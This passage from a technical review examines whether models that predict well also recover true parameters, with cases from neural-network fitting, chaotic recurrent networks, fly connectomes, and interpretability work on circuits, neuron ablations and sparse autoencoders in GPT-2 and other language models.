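Four directions with equal variance give an effective dimension of 4, while two directions with variances of 9 and 1 give $100/82$, or about 1.2. After fitting, the effective dimensions of the 20 networks ranged from 16 (CLIP ResNet-50 again) to 218 (EfficientNet B7). An increase of one standard deviation in the generator's effective dimension reduced its lead by almost half a standard deviation, perhaps because a generator that uses more directions has more to relearn from the same answers.

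The evidence for dimension is weaker than the evidence for shift. When Avitan and Golan used a different measure of dimension, its effect was no longer statistically significant, but the effect of shift was still significant. Both effects are correlations across only 20 networks, and nobody has changed a network's shift while holding everything else fixed.

On the actual human judgments, CLIP ResNet-50 came first with an accuracy of 59.6%, but its lead over a vision transformer, ViT-L/16, with 59.3%, wasn't statistically significant. Even a clear lead would have been weak evidence that people represent pictures the way CLIP ResNet-50 does, because in the simulations it also tended to come first when another model had generated the data.

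### Flexible and rigid fitting

The obvious remedy is to allow less adjustment. Here is how well the 20 networks predicted the human judgments at three levels of freedom, where guessing would score 33%:

| What the researcher may adjust | Average accuracy | Best network | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2% | 53.7% | 36.9% |
| The strength of each unit | 49.4% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
| Any linear mixture of units | 55.5% | 59.6% | 50.7% |

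Full flexibility adds 12 points to the average and nearly halves the gap between the best and worst networks, from 17 points to 9. But when Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations at different levels of flexibility, they found that recovery of the generator got worse as predictions of human judgments got better. Someone who chose the fitting method by accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that distinguishes the candidates least.

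However, the rigid simulations fitted the generator under the same restriction as the candidates, so the restriction was correct by construction. A real target may well mix its activities. A rigid test would then partly measure how well a network's individual units happen to line up with the target's, and network B from the small example could score lower than a worse model for that reason alone.

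Some of the flexibility also seems unnecessary. A matrix that reduces each network's activity to 30 dimensions predicts human judgments with an average accuracy of 55.7%, no worse than the full matrix.

Avitan and Golan suggest changing the test triplets as well as the fit. Their triplets were random, and all the fitted networks presumably agree on many of them. Triplets chosen because the networks disagree would help distinguish the networks, like the case $x_1 = 1, x_2 = 0$ in the previous section. They also recommend that researchers run recovery simulations with realistic noise. If the model that generated the simulated data often fails to rank first, a ranking from the same procedure on real data deserves little trust. Even if it always ranks first, this is only modest reassurance, because the true model of a real target is usually not among the candidates.

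### Good weights, bad forecasts

In those simulations, a wrong model could predict better than the right one. A model with almost exactly the right parameters can also predict badly if the target's activity feeds back into the target.

Yu and Huang (2025), in *Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction*, simulated a recurrent network of 200 units as the teacher. The activity $x_i$ of each unit changes at the rate

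$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(x_j)$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. They drew the connections at random with variance $g^2/200$, so the number $g$, called the gain, controls how strongly the units drive one another. A student network with the same equation and unknown connections then learned to predict the teacher's next step from its current state. The training data were the first 500 steps of 100 runs.

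Recovery is much easier here than from the outputs of a feedforward network. The student is given the activity of every unit, so it is clear which unit is which, and the next step is a weighted sum of known quantities. Estimating the connections is therefore essentially linear regression.

At a gain of 0.8, the teacher's activity dies away. The student recovered the connections, and when Yu and Huang started both networks in the same state and let them run, the networks' activity matched. At a gain of 1.2, the teacher's activity settled into a repeating cycle, and the student's forecasts still matched it. At a gain of 2, the teacher is chaotic. The student's connections were again very close to the true ones, and its next-step error was tiny, but its forecast eventually drifted away from the teacher's activity, at a different and unpredictable time for each unit.

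In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Chaos usually concerns a small difference in the starting state, but here the starting states were identical and the small difference was in the connections. Yu and Huang analysed this by comparing a very large teacher with a slightly altered copy. Below a gain of 1, the distance between the two paths shrinks to zero. Above 1, it grows. (With only 200 units, a gain slightly above 1 can still produce a regular cycle, which is why the forecasts at 1.2 held up.)

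The length of time for which a forecast is usable is roughly

$$T_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{e_1}$$

where $e_1$ is the error after the first step, $\delta$ is the largest acceptable error and $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose errors double in every unit of time, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.69. With a first error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the forecast lasts about 6.6 units of time. Making the connections ten times more accurate extends it by only 3.3 units. In Yu and Huang's simulations, extra training data lengthened the usable forecast at first and then stopped helping.

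How well the student at a gain of 2 predicts therefore depends on what is being predicted. It predicts the next step almost perfectly but cannot predict one unit's activity far ahead. Yu and Huang note that the general character of the behaviour is relatively easy to identify, so the student could still correctly forecast that the activity never settles down.

The same choice comes up with language models, because each word a model produces becomes part of its next input. A nearly perfect copy would occasionally produce a different word, and the two texts could diverge from there. Comparing the two models' next-word probabilities on the same text avoids this problem, much as the next-step test does for the recurrent network. But it would not show whether the copy behaves like the original over a long task.

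### When the wiring is known

Neuroscientists increasingly face the reverse situation. They have a map of which neurons connect to which (a connectome) for parts of the fly's brain, but they don't know the properties of the individual neurons. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this case with teacher and student networks that share their wiring but not their neurons' parameters.

*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* summarises the theory that a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but that recordings from a small subset of the neurons can identify the correct one. The neurons' unknown gains pose a problem similar to that of $a$ and $b$ in $b(ax)$.

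Predicting a neuron's activity does not require recovering its parameters. Suppose a neuron outputs $\tanh(kx)$ and its input is always close to 1 or −1. With $k = 4$, the output at $x = 1$ is 0.9993, and with $k = 8$ it is 1.0000. If the true $k$ is 4, a student with $k = 8$ would predict this neuron almost perfectly. But if somebody reduced the input to 0.1, the neuron would output 0.38 and the student would output 0.66.

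Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested a model of a real system in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network with the fly's measured wiring and tuned the unknown parameters so that it could detect visual motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity from 26 studies. This is impressive because the network was trained to detect motion, not to match the recordings. But the agreement can't show that the tuned parameters match the fly's, which are unknown.

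The result also seems more encouraging than the theory, in which wiring often fails to determine activity. Part of the reason may be that real neurons connect to few others, since Lappalainen and colleagues show that their strategy is more likely to succeed when connections are sparse.

Building correct facts about the mechanism into a model can also improve its predictions of interventions. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard recurrent networks with ones that have biological features, such as realistic connections between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Optogenetic perturbations use light to control the activity of chosen neurons. Some of the added features improved predictions under perturbation, both in simulated data and in recordings from mice.

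Where the wiring is unknown, a researcher may have to choose between students with different internal activity. *When predict can also explain* proposes choosing by few-shot prediction, which tests how well a student's internal activity predicts new quantities after only a few examples. The paper tests the method on artificial recordings from a 64-unit teacher that has learned to remember two bits. The method is plausible because a student with superfluous internal activity may need more examples to learn which parts of it to ignore.

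### Four combinations

Good and bad recovery can each occur with good and bad prediction:

| | Predicts well | Predicts badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Parameters recovered** | Yu and Huang's student at gains of 0.8 and 1.2 | The student at a gain of 2, far into the future |
| **Parameters not recovered** | The growth-factor model, with 48 very uncertain parameters; $a = 6, b = 1$ as a model of $b(ax)$ | An epidemic model with $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$ when the truth is 0.3 and 10, at the peak |

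The lower left and upper right cells have opposite causes. The growth-factor model can predict well despite large errors in its parameters, whereas even tiny parameter errors eventually ruin the forecast for the chaotic network. Predictive accuracy therefore cannot be used to judge parameter recovery, or the reverse, without knowing how sensitive the behaviour is to the parameters.

An inferred model's column can also depend on the test. The chaotic student belongs in the upper left if the test is predicting the next step, and the epidemic model belongs in the lower left if the test is predicting the first days of the outbreak.

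The wrong networks that predicted best in Avitan and Golan's simulations belong in the lower left, but they are more troubling than the others there. The model with $a = 6$ and $b = 1$ only matches the true model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, whereas these networks predicted held-out data better than the true generator did, because the generator's $W$ had to be re-estimated from limited data.

### When prediction can choose between causal models

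Sometimes the wrong model predicts better however much data there is. Suppose an engineer wants to know how strongly an activity $x$ at an early layer of a network affects an activity $y$ at a later one. Further on, a third activity $z$ adds the two together:

$$y = x + e, \qquad z = x + y + u$$

Here $x$ and the other influences, $e$ and $u$, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of $x$ on $y$ is 1.

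| Inferred model of y | Estimated effect of x | Average squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses x only | 1 | 1 |
| Uses x and z | 0 | 0.5 |

When both activities are available, the best prediction of $y$ is $z/2$, and $x$ adds nothing to it. The second model halves the error, and held-out data will confirm its advantage no matter how much is collected, but an engineer who read its coefficients as effects would wrongly conclude that $x$ has no influence on $y$. If somebody intervenes to raise $z$ by 1, the second model predicts that $y$ will rise by 0.5, but $y$ doesn't change, because it comes earlier in the network than $z$.

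Statisticians call $z$ a collider, because the arrows from $x$ and $y$ meet there. Scholz and Bürkner included one in a large simulation of when prediction can stand in for recovery. They wanted to estimate the effect of $x$ on $y$ in the presence of four other variables:

| Other variable | What it does to the estimated effect of x |
|---|---|
| Causes both x and y | Leaving it out biases the estimate |
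| Causes y only | Leaving it out makes the estimate less precise |
| Causes x only | Including it makes the estimate less precise |
| Collider, caused by both x and y | Including it biases the estimate |

The ideal model includes the first two variables and leaves out the others. Scholz and Bürkner compared it with four models that each differ from it by one variable, and they also varied the assumed distribution of $y$ and the function linking it to the explanatory variables. They fitted 60 models to each of 28,800 generated datasets. They concluded that predictive accuracy is a safe proxy for parameter recovery only when the candidate models are sufficiently consistent with the true causal structure.

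*Some models are useful, but how do we know which ones?* explains what causal consistency requires. If $x$ causes $y$, a causally consistent model computes $y$ from $x$, not $x$ from $y$. A consistent model can still give untrustworthy estimates if it fits a straight line where the true relationship curves. Once a researcher has excluded the models with the wrong variables, predictive accuracy on held-out data can help choose between the line and the curve.

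The simulation covers only one causal graph and a family of fairly simple statistical models, with a few coefficients to estimate. Avitan and Golan's vision networks each had hundreds of thousands of adjustable parameters or more, and their results suggest that causal consistency would not be enough for models that flexible. The model that generated their data had the right structure by construction and still lost the comparison more than a fifth of the time.

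The causal graph also has to come from somewhere other than the data being predicted. An engineer with access to a network's internals is better placed than most scientists, because the architecture determines the order of the computation. In the example, it shows that $z$ comes after $y$ and should be left out. A customer who sees only outputs doesn't have this information. The architecture rules out backward influences, but it doesn't show which of the many permitted connections produce a given behaviour.

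## Circuits and algorithms found inside networks

A network's architecture permits far more connections than any one behaviour requires, so a researcher explaining a behaviour has to identify which connections produce it and what they compute. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this and test whether either leads to a single explanation. A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, or propose an algorithm and then look for where the network runs it.

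### Scoring a circuit and scoring an algorithm

The usual score for a circuit is its circuit error. If $g(x)$ is the whole network's output and $S(x)$ is the output of the circuit running alone, the circuit error on $n$ inputs is

$$E_{\text{circ}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x_i) = g(x_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. This is a prediction error, with the circuit as the inferred model. The researcher also has to decide what the excluded connections carry, which is usually either zero or the values they had on some other input.

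Interpreting a circuit means saying what each part computes. Take a network with two hidden units that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + y), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x + y - 0.5), \qquad \text{output} = 3h_1 - 4h_2$$

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

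A cut-off turns each unit's activity into a 0 or a 1. With cut-offs of 0.5 for unit 1 and 1 for unit 2, unit 1 computes OR (at least one input is 1) and unit 2 computes AND (both are). With cut-offs of 1.5 and 0.25, unit 1 computes AND and unit 2 computes OR. In both interpretations, the output is "OR but not AND". Méloux and colleagues call an interpretation consistent if applying its logic gates to the 0s and 1s always gives the same result as running the network. Both interpretations are consistent, although the gates for units 1 and 2 are swapped.

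Researchers who start from an algorithm use the transplant test that Sutter and colleagues examined. They copy the activity $h$ of the chosen units from a run on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$, and make the same swap in the algorithm with the variable $v$ that those units supposedly hold. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ agree:

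$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[N(b_i;\, h \leftarrow h(s_i)) = A(b_i;\, v \leftarrow v(s_i))\big]$$

In the XOR network, suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and unit 1 is swapped. Its activity rises from 1 to 2, so the output becomes $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, which counts as a 1 if the threshold is 0.5. If unit 1 computes OR, its variable was already 1, and the algorithm still outputs 1. If unit 1 computes AND, its variable changes from 0 to 1, and the algorithm wrongly outputs 0. The interpretation with OR in unit 1 is right for every possible swap of a single unit, while the one with AND in unit 1 is wrong for every swap that changes the unit's activity. The swaps therefore distinguish two interpretations that give the same output on every ordinary input.

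### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their first network, also trained on XOR, had two hidden layers of three units each. They ran each possible circuit as its own network, and 85 had zero error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

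Starting from algorithms didn't give a unique answer either. They tested only two of the 56 candidate logical formulas for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas had perfect placements, so the swaps couldn't identify the algorithm or its location.

They then trained many networks on various logic gates and varied the width of the hidden layers:

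| Explanations counted | Median at width 2 | Median at width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations of perfect circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect placements of algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect placement. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

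Training a network on more gates at once lowered the counts, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected a network trained on more gates to have less spare capacity for each one. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of interpretations.

The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. If ten connections in a network make no difference to its output, a circuit can include or exclude each of them, so one explanation is counted as $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ circuits. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different groups of units as two incompatible explanations. That difference matters to an engineer who wants to edit the units, but not to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. The disagreement between the two XOR formulas is harder to dismiss.

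A more serious limit is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has very little behaviour to match. Méloux and colleagues therefore trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could search only its last few layers, which were three units wide, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. The whole network has at least that many if its earlier layers contain any valid circuit. Realistic data evidently don't remove the problem, but the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that anyone who thinks so should show why the problem would disappear.

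### Different circuits for one task in GPT-2

The problem seems to persist in GPT-2, a small language model by current standards. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how it completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is "Ann". They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections and searched for a small set that does the task when all the others carry zero. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit.

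This gave two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. After 20 searches, 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

They also prove, under some assumptions about how the connections' effects add up, that such rivals should exist. Suppose four connections raise the score of the right name by 1, 2, 3 and 4. Those worth 1 and 4 together raise it by 5, and so do those worth 2 and 3. As a network grows, the number of possible sets of connections grows so fast that many sets must have nearly the same total. The test is also easy to pass, because a circuit only has to score "Ann" above "Tom", whatever the exact scores.

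A stricter test allows less variation among the circuits that pass it. With another search method, Chen and colleagues required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for every possible next word, and the least similar pair shared 34% of their combined connections. When the circuits only had to get the name right, the least similar pair shared 6.4%.

The evidence against a common core is weaker than the paper suggests. The 11 connections found in every circuit get over 90% of the sentences right on their own. Three of them form a single path from the input to the output, and that path alone gets 86.7% right. Without these three connections, the circuits' average accuracy falls to 52.3%, about as good as guessing. When Chen and colleagues ran the network without the 1,158-connection circuit, accuracy was 46%, even though all but 96 of the other circuit's connections remained. The few shared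 connections therefore seem to account for much of the circuits' accuracy.

Chen and colleagues reply that none of the three is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, although removing any two cuts it to about 31%. They also split the sentences by the order of the names and, for each order, found a working circuit that used none of the three. The core seems necessary only for a circuit that must handle both orders, so which parts count as essential depends on the test sentences.

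The search may also partly build a mechanism that the full model doesn't rely on, because it adjusts about 32,500 on-off switches until the remaining connections do the task. Running the search on a network with random weights would give a useful baseline, as random networks did for the fitted maps of Sutter and colleagues.

### Twelve neurons and all their subsets

Researchers often make the more modest claim that changing a particular group of neurons changes the model's answer. When Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B, its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". In the single-author preprint *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how much of such a group is necessary, using Yavuz's own groups of 12 neurons in models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12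 has only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, so Yavuz could test them all.

The questions take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model must first identify Simba and then answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity on the first step alone. In this example, the first step asks who the main character is, and the answer counts as flipped when the model scores "Simba" higher than "Scar".

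| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, questions also flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | Smallest subset that flips an answer, across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Changing 12 random neurons in the same way never flipped an answer.

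Two separate subsets that each flip the answer need not be two mechanisms. Yavuz found that a subset's effect was roughly the sum of its neurons' individual effects, scaled down a little. Suppose four neurons each cut the right answer's lead by 2. If the lead is 3, any two of them flip the answer, so the four contain two separate pairs that each suffice. If the lead is 7, it takes all four, even though each neuron does the same thing as before.

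The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results. Scoring only whether the answer flips may therefore explain much of the apparent multiplicity. A score based on how far the lead falls would distinguish a pair of neurons from all four.

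The result also depends on what replaces the neurons' activity. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because their activity barely varies between questions. It typically has a magnitude of about 2.5 and differs by only about 0.12 from its average on the other questions. Zeroing the neurons removes a signal that all the answers depend on, but nothing suggests that they carry information about Paris or any other particular capital.

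They had nevertheless passed the usual checks. Random neurons had no such effect, and the effect carried over to rephrased and new questions. In the two-step questions, by contrast, replacing neurons' values with those from another question could be as damaging as zeroing them, so their values do depend on the question.

Yavuz had at most 11 usable questions per model and changed activity only at the last position in the prompt. The subsets come only from 12 neurons, chosen by a method that favours neurons that matter individually. Separate subsets could exist elsewhere in the model even where the table lists none.

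### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give the example of a network with three hidden units that simply copies its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

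Researchers often swap a direction, a fixed mixture of units, instead of a single unit. For example, the direction could be equal parts of units 1 and 2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. The swap raises both units by 2, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for the source input. The direction gets a perfect score even though it normally has no effect on the output, because the swap uses the variation in unit 1 to activate unit 2.

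Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2, on the same task of naming the recipient. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swapping it changes the outputs as intended. The direction was meant to encode the order of the two names. They searched for it in a layer of hidden units that earlier research had found unimportant for the task, and in the running total to which every layer adds its results.

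| What they swapped | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect what follows directly | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the hidden layer loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer doesn't help. Similarly, in the copying network, swapping both units 1 and 2 completely gives hidden values of (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. The direction in the running total keeps most of its effect without its disconnected part, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as faithful to how the model works.

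Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, got similar results in GPT-2 but rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that flipping only 4% of the answers means the search found nothing. They also point out that the fall in the right name's lead can be misleading. If the name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead falls by about half, but the answer doesn't change. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several parts of a network often share a job, and that three parts that each halved the lead would together change the answer. The reply's criticism of another experiment, on factual recall, is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

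Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad. In the copying network, unit 3 is the right direction. It has a disconnected part because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

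However, their calculation uses a direction of length 0.45, while Makelov and colleagues define a swap with directions of length 1. Rescaling the direction to length 1 gives an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. The reply predicts in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test still doesn't work in the copying network, because the mixture of units 1 and 2 also passes after rescaling. Because this network has a single output, every direction that has any effect becomes the same one, (0, 2, 1), once its disconnected part is removed. GPT-2's hidden layer feeds 768 outputs instead of one, so the test can be more informative there.

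Both sides recognise that the copying network has no preferred set of axes. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer gives the mixture of units 1 and 2 the role of unit 3. This rotation is a symmetry, like those of the query and key matrices. Makelov and colleagues still consider the hidden-layer direction illusory because a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix parts that the architecture keeps separate.

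Méloux and colleagues see the exchange as a disagreement about what an explanation is for, since a direction can predict and control the output without showing the real mechanism. In the copying network, this holds only for swaps along the direction itself. The hypothesis that units 1 and 2 carry the input predicts that swapping both completely will change the output, but the output stays the same. Testing predictions can therefore reveal that a swap has activated a dormant pathway, if the tests include a complete swap of both units.

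### When any algorithm fits

A direction is a restricted way of matching a network to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues proved that any algorithm can fit if the map can be any invertible function. They also showed experimentally that a flexible map can hide where a computation takes place. They trained a small network to say whether two comparisons, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$, have the same answer. An algorithm that first makes the two comparisons fitted the early layers much better than the third layer when they used linear maps, but it fitted every layer almost perfectly when they used a flexible map.

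They could even map an algorithm for naming the recipient onto language models too small to do the task. But accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the map had not seen during fitting, so the map had apparently learned about the particular names used in fitting. The proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting, since it builds a map from complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. It doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

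Testing on new names is therefore better than testing on more sentences with the old ones. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a linear map could also score higher than the language model did on the task itself, which suggests that even a simple map can supply some of the answer.

### What remains of "the" circuit

If prediction is the only criterion, all circuits that pass the same tests are equally acceptable as the explanation. Physicists accept a similar situation in mechanics, where, as Méloux and colleagues mention, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results.

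Rival circuits that give the same answers can still make different predictions about what happens when an engineer cuts a connection that only one of them contains. A researcher with 20 circuits for one task could use them as Brown and colleagues used their many parameter sets for the growth-factor model, by running all 20 on a new kind of sentence and comparing their answers. This would show whether the evidence is enough to determine the answer, although all 20 could agree and still be wrong.

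Researchers who want one explanation could choose the sparsest. But Méloux and colleagues still found ties in their small networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different algorithm. In GPT-2, the three-connection path is wrong about 13% of the time, while circuits of about 1,000 connections are almost always right, so researchers would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller circuit. Training is also not guaranteed to produce the simplest mechanism, so even if one explanation is the sparsest, it could be wrong.

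Méloux and colleagues see more promise in a stricter form of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. It would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. An explanation of the copying network could then not ignore unit 3, because swapping its value changes the output. But the circuits that Chen and colleagues found already meet part of this standard, since GPT-2 fails at the task without the connections in either one, and many such circuits still exist. Sutter and colleagues' proof also applies to a version of causal abstraction, so a stricter standard would also have to limit which maps are allowed.

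Other researchers propose applying several criteria at once. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework, based on cognitive neuroscience, that tests an explanation at several levels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common evaluation framework with five dimensions. Yavuz suggests reporting three things about any group of neurons: the effect of giving them values from other inputs, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the answer's original lead.

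More tests help only if they can fail for different reasons. The neurons in the capital experiment passed the comparison with random neurons and the tests on rephrased and new questions, but all of these tests set the neurons' activity to zero. Only replacing that activity with values from other questions showed that it hardly depended on the question.

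## Features found by sparse autoencoders

A circuit is easier to interpret if each of its parts stands for one thing, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and the methods meant to separate the features.

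One of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions. The list $z$, called the code, gives the strength of each direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

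$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight $\alpha$, which discourages using many directions at once. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

The dictionary $D$ is an inferred model of the network's activity, and its prediction error is the reconstruction error on held-out activations. Parameter recovery would mean finding the directions that the network uses. Reordering the columns of $D$ only relabels the directions, and training normally fixes each column's length at 1 to rule out rescaling. But neither term of the objective measures what later layers do with the directions.

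### Features that always occur together

Suppose a network's activation vector has two numbers, and the network stores "this text is in French" as (1, 0) and "this text is a contract" as (0, 1). In the data, every French text is a contract and every contract is in French, with both features at the same strength. All activations are then multiples of (1, 1), and a single direction can reconstruct them:

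| Dictionary | Code for (1, 1) | Sparsity penalty, without $\alpha$ | Squared error at (1, 1) | Squared error at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training favours the single direction because it is sparser, as in the earlier example of speech and music that always occur together. A French poem would reveal the difference.

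An intervention might also show whether the network treats the two features separately. Suppose a later unit computes a weighted sum of the two numbers and outputs 6 when the activation is (1, 1). An engineer sets the activation to (1, 0), which contains half as much of the joint direction. An output of 6 would mean that the unit reads the French feature separately. An output of 3 would mean that it responds only to the joint direction and so treats the two features as one. The merged dictionary would then describe the network better than the list of features we started from. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that networks sometimes merge correlated features themselves, so a dictionary can differ from the features in the data and still describe the network accurately.

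A sparse autoencoder may not recover two features even when one of them sometimes occurs alone. Suppose (1, 0) now stands for "this word begins with S" and (0, 1) for "this word is *short*". The first feature often occurs alone but the second never does, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs both exactly, and its penalty at (1, 1) is again 1.41, instead of 2 with the original directions. Its feature for S does not activate on the word "short".

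Shi and colleagues describe a real case of this, called absorption, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where a feature for that particular word activated instead. Switching off the "short" feature cut the lead of the correct first letter by more than 6 points on the model's internal scale, while switching off any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Removing the S direction from the "short" feature eliminated the effect. This is good evidence of absorption for one feature in one dictionary. The rates of absorption they report across many dictionaries, up to about 35%, depend on three thresholds set by hand.

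### A unique code and a unique dictionary

Several dictionaries fit the two-number example, but the code can be ambiguous even when the dictionary is fixed. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (1, 1) can be written as the first direction plus the second, or as about 1.41 times the third.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent, which means that some combination of them, with no strength equal to zero, adds up to nothing. If each code has at most $m$ active features, the code is unique whenever

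$$\text{spark}(D) > 2m$$

To see why, suppose two such codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ nonzero entries. If the codes differed, some set of at most $2m$ columns of $D$ would be linearly dependent, which the condition forbids. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so the code is unique with one active feature but not with two.

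For GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 numbers, a dictionary with 64 active features per vector needs a spark of at least 129. Randomly drawn directions easily meet this condition because, with probability 1, any 768 of them are linearly independent. Checking whether a trained dictionary meets it is difficult because computing the spark is NP-hard.

The condition applies when the dictionary is already known. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are independent, so each activation has exactly one code in terms of them, but the direction (0.71, 0.71) explains the French contracts just as well. The dictionary is unique only if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

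Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) seem to overlook this in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. Their theorem concerns a training objective that rewards good reconstruction from the first few features alone. It states that only the true dictionary minimises this objective if that dictionary meets the spark condition, all strengths are non-negative, and the features are listed from most to least frequent. The French contracts are a counterexample. If (0.71, 0.71) is listed first, the first feature reconstructs everything, but if (1, 0) is listed first, it leaves half of the squared length unexplained. The true dictionary therefore doesn't minimise the objective.

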